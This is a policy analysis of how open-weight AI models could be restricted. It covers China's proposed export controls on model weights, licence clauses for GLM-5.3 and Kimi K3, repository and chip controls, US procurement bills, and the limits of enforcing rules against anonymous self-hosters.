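The American order on Fable 5 stopped foreigners from using a hosted model. China would do the opposite, letting foreigners use its hosted models freely but restricting the copies they need for self-hosting. Chinese developers could then monitor more foreign customers, which may worry Western governments.

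The rule is less clear about weights that a developer publishes for everyone. Technology already in the public domain is exempt, so the rule would not apply to models that people can download now. A ministry spokesperson promised that new releases would be cleared as soon as the developer files, but an analyst quoted in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) said it was unclear what this would mean in practice. If clearance is automatic, the rule would mainly give Beijing advance notice of releases, but if officials can delay or refuse it, they would decide which new Chinese models the rest of the world can self-host.

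One part of the announcement is already in force. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before they transfer a listed technology abroad, license it to a foreign user or let a foreign owner take control of it. The requirement covers exports already under way on that date. Registration gives the government a record of what companies are exporting, but it is not a licence. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases.

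The consultation closed on 15 November, and the licensing rules were apparently still a draft in early December. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still treated them as a proposal on 3 December, in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). The final version could be stricter or looser. In August, Webster (2026) pointed out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a speech that also called for "security and controllability". Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can stop open releases, though it isn't doing so now.

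China could probably enforce such a rule against its own large developers, which need the government's goodwill and can't easily hide a model they want the world to use. A developer may not escape the rule by moving abroad. Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, but the deal was reversed after a Chinese security review. ChinaTalk says a similar deal would now also fall under export controls.

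### What happens if the best weights stop coming

The critics' argument depends on a steady supply of good open-weight models, and the strongest ones are mostly Chinese. In Epoch AI's May comparison, open models were 8 points behind the frontier on its capabilities index, and the frontier was rising by 14 points a year. If nobody published a better open model for a year, the gap would grow to 22 points, or about 19 months of progress at that pace.

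The draft rule may already have affected releases. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* in mid-November that Alibaba had launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent removed some offensive cyber abilities from Hy4 before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. These decisions followed the proposal, but the companies may have had other reasons. Alibaba can charge more easily for a model that only it can host, and Z.ai was already taking precautions in August. A developer might instead rush out a large model before the rule takes effect.

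The parameter test would have little direct effect on people with small machines. At 4 bits each, 2 trillion parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory on a server with eight H100s. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would need 1,400 gigabytes, which wouldn't fit on two of those servers. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue-sharing deals with US tech giants* reports that analysts expect few users to run Kimi K3 themselves. The indirect effect could be larger, because developers can distil large models into ones that fit on a gaming card.

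Companies that sell hosted models can also slow the improvement of open models by making their own harder to copy. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes measures that Anthropic announced in October to stop customers from extracting Claude's reasoning on a large scale. Anthropic says it has cut the amount of reasoning that customers can extract by 90 to 99 percent. The effect on open models depends on how heavily Chinese developers relied on copying, which outsiders don't know.

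American companies could replace some of the supply. In October, Reflection AI published its first open-weight model, Beam, which has 501 billion parameters. Nvidia has committed $26 billion over five years to open-weight AI, according to Tunguz, and it profits from chip sales even if it gives the models away. A Chinese restriction would therefore probably set open models back without stopping their progress. I expect the setback to be largest for difficult cyber work and long agentic tasks, where open models are already weakest.

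### Repositories and serving platforms

Most people get published models from a repository such as Hugging Face. Repositories can restrict access. For example, Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, a demonstration page, requires users to log in and wait for someone to review their request. Such restrictions could work for a model that has never been public, but they are much less useful for one that thousands of people already have.

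Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 quantized versions. Removing the original would leave those copies in circulation, and their owners could upload them to a repository in another country. Laws that bind repositories can therefore make a model harder to find, but they can't keep it from a determined user.

Serving platforms are easier to regulate because they have to keep running the model and billing customers. Some developers already restrict them through licences. According to *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), many Chinese developers adopted standard licences with few conditions in 2025. Two of the best-known models of 2026, however, have stricter terms.

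When the weights for Z.ai's flagship model came out, the licence was almost the same as the permissive MIT licence apart from one clause, according to *GLM-5.3* by the IT firm noze. Under that clause, a company that sells access to models, and whose group has revenue above $10 billion in any 12 months, must pass a Z.ai security review before using the model commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The clause doesn't apply to products that merely contain the model as a feature, or to services that pass requests on to another host.

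Kimi K3's licence sets a far lower threshold, requiring model hosts with revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use (quoted in Willison, 2026). Seven providers were offering the model through OpenRouter when Willison wrote, so the condition had not kept it off the market.

Developers can enforce these terms against Amazon or Microsoft, which have lawyers and a lot to lose, but they would struggle to find a small violator. A company of any size can run GLM-5.3 only for its own staff without triggering the clause. The licences might even encourage some self-hosting, because if a large cloud company won't accept Z.ai's review, its customers have to use a smaller platform or run the model themselves. The clause might also disqualify Z.ai from any exemption the EU's AI Act gives to models with free and open-source licences. Z.ai's smaller GLM-5.3-Flash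 has the ordinary MIT licence, and by 2 September people had downloaded it almost five times as often as the flagship.

### Chip sellers

Chip sellers can refuse a prohibited buyer, and the November 2026 rule also makes them check who rents computing power in foreign data centres. The American rules control where chips go and who uses them, but they don't control which downloaded models a lawful owner of those chips runs.

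Even the existing rules are hard to enforce. AsiaOne reports renewed anger in Washington over smuggling cases that went unpunished. Users can also avoid American chips altogether. According to noze, GLM-5.3 came with instructions for running it on Ascend chips, made by the Chinese company Huawei. And if someone uses one ordinary server, or a graphics card bought for games, regulators may have no sale to examine.

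### American restrictions on using Chinese models

The United States had no general ban on Chinese open-weight models in late 2026. Officials had discussed punishing Chinese developers for copying American models, and Lawfare quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying sanctions were "on the table". But AsiaOne reported on 20 November that the government had not yet restricted or punished any Chinese AI company.

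In mid-October, Zhou described two proposals in Congress, neither yet law, that would set rules for the government's own suppliers. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced that month, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them, with some exceptions. Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would ban many Chinese models from the Defense Department, along with models substantially derived from them through fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging.

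An agency could enforce such a rule by making suppliers declare which models they use and cancelling the contracts of those that lie. Proving that a model derives from a banned one would be harder, especially if the developer trained it on the banned model's answers instead of copying its weights. Zhou expects that such rules could also discourage the use of banned models outside government, because a company with federal customers may not want to maintain two versions of its software.

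The White House and the Treasury have also discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. AsiaOne's report cites Airbnb, which runs its customer-service agent on Qwen, as an example of a company the plan would cover. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. Disclosure would embarrass well-known companies, but little-known businesses have less reputation to lose, and criminals would ignore the rule.

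Export law can also make self-hosting the safer choice. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* warns that a company can break American export rules by how it uses a Chinese model. An aerospace engineer who pastes controlled technical data into a chat page hosted in China could be exporting it. Running the same model on the company's own isolated server would send nothing to China.

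### Large companies and anonymous operators

Fraud and hacking are illegal whether someone uses a self-hosted model or ChatGPT to commit them. A hospital that puts patient records into its own model must still protect them, and a bank is still responsible if it uses its own model to reject loan applicants unlawfully. The EU's ban on practices such as social scoring also applies to companies that run their own models.

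A company that moves from a hosted model to its own servers escapes the AI provider's monitoring, but most other rules still apply to it. Large companies can seldom keep their use of a model secret for long. Thomson Reuters, for example, has said publicly that its Qwen-based model runs entirely on its own infrastructure. Two congressional committee chairmen wrote to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as part of an investigation into Chinese models. Companies like these have auditors, insurers, customers and former employees who may complain. A court can order them to hand over their logs, and a regulator can fine them.

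The same laws affect an anonymous operator only if investigators can identify it. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Hacking was presumably already illegal in nearly all of them. In a hypothetical case, a company has a 30 percent chance of paying a $1 million penalty for misusing a model, while an anonymous operator has a 0.1 percent chance. The expected penalty is $300,000 for the company and $1,000 for the operator, so the same law can deter a bank but have almost no effect on a scammer.

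A government could require everyone who self-hosts a capable model to register it and keep logs. Large companies would probably comply, which would somewhat reduce their customers' privacy. Anonymous operators would have no reason to comply, and finding them would mean searching private computers on a scale that few democracies would accept.
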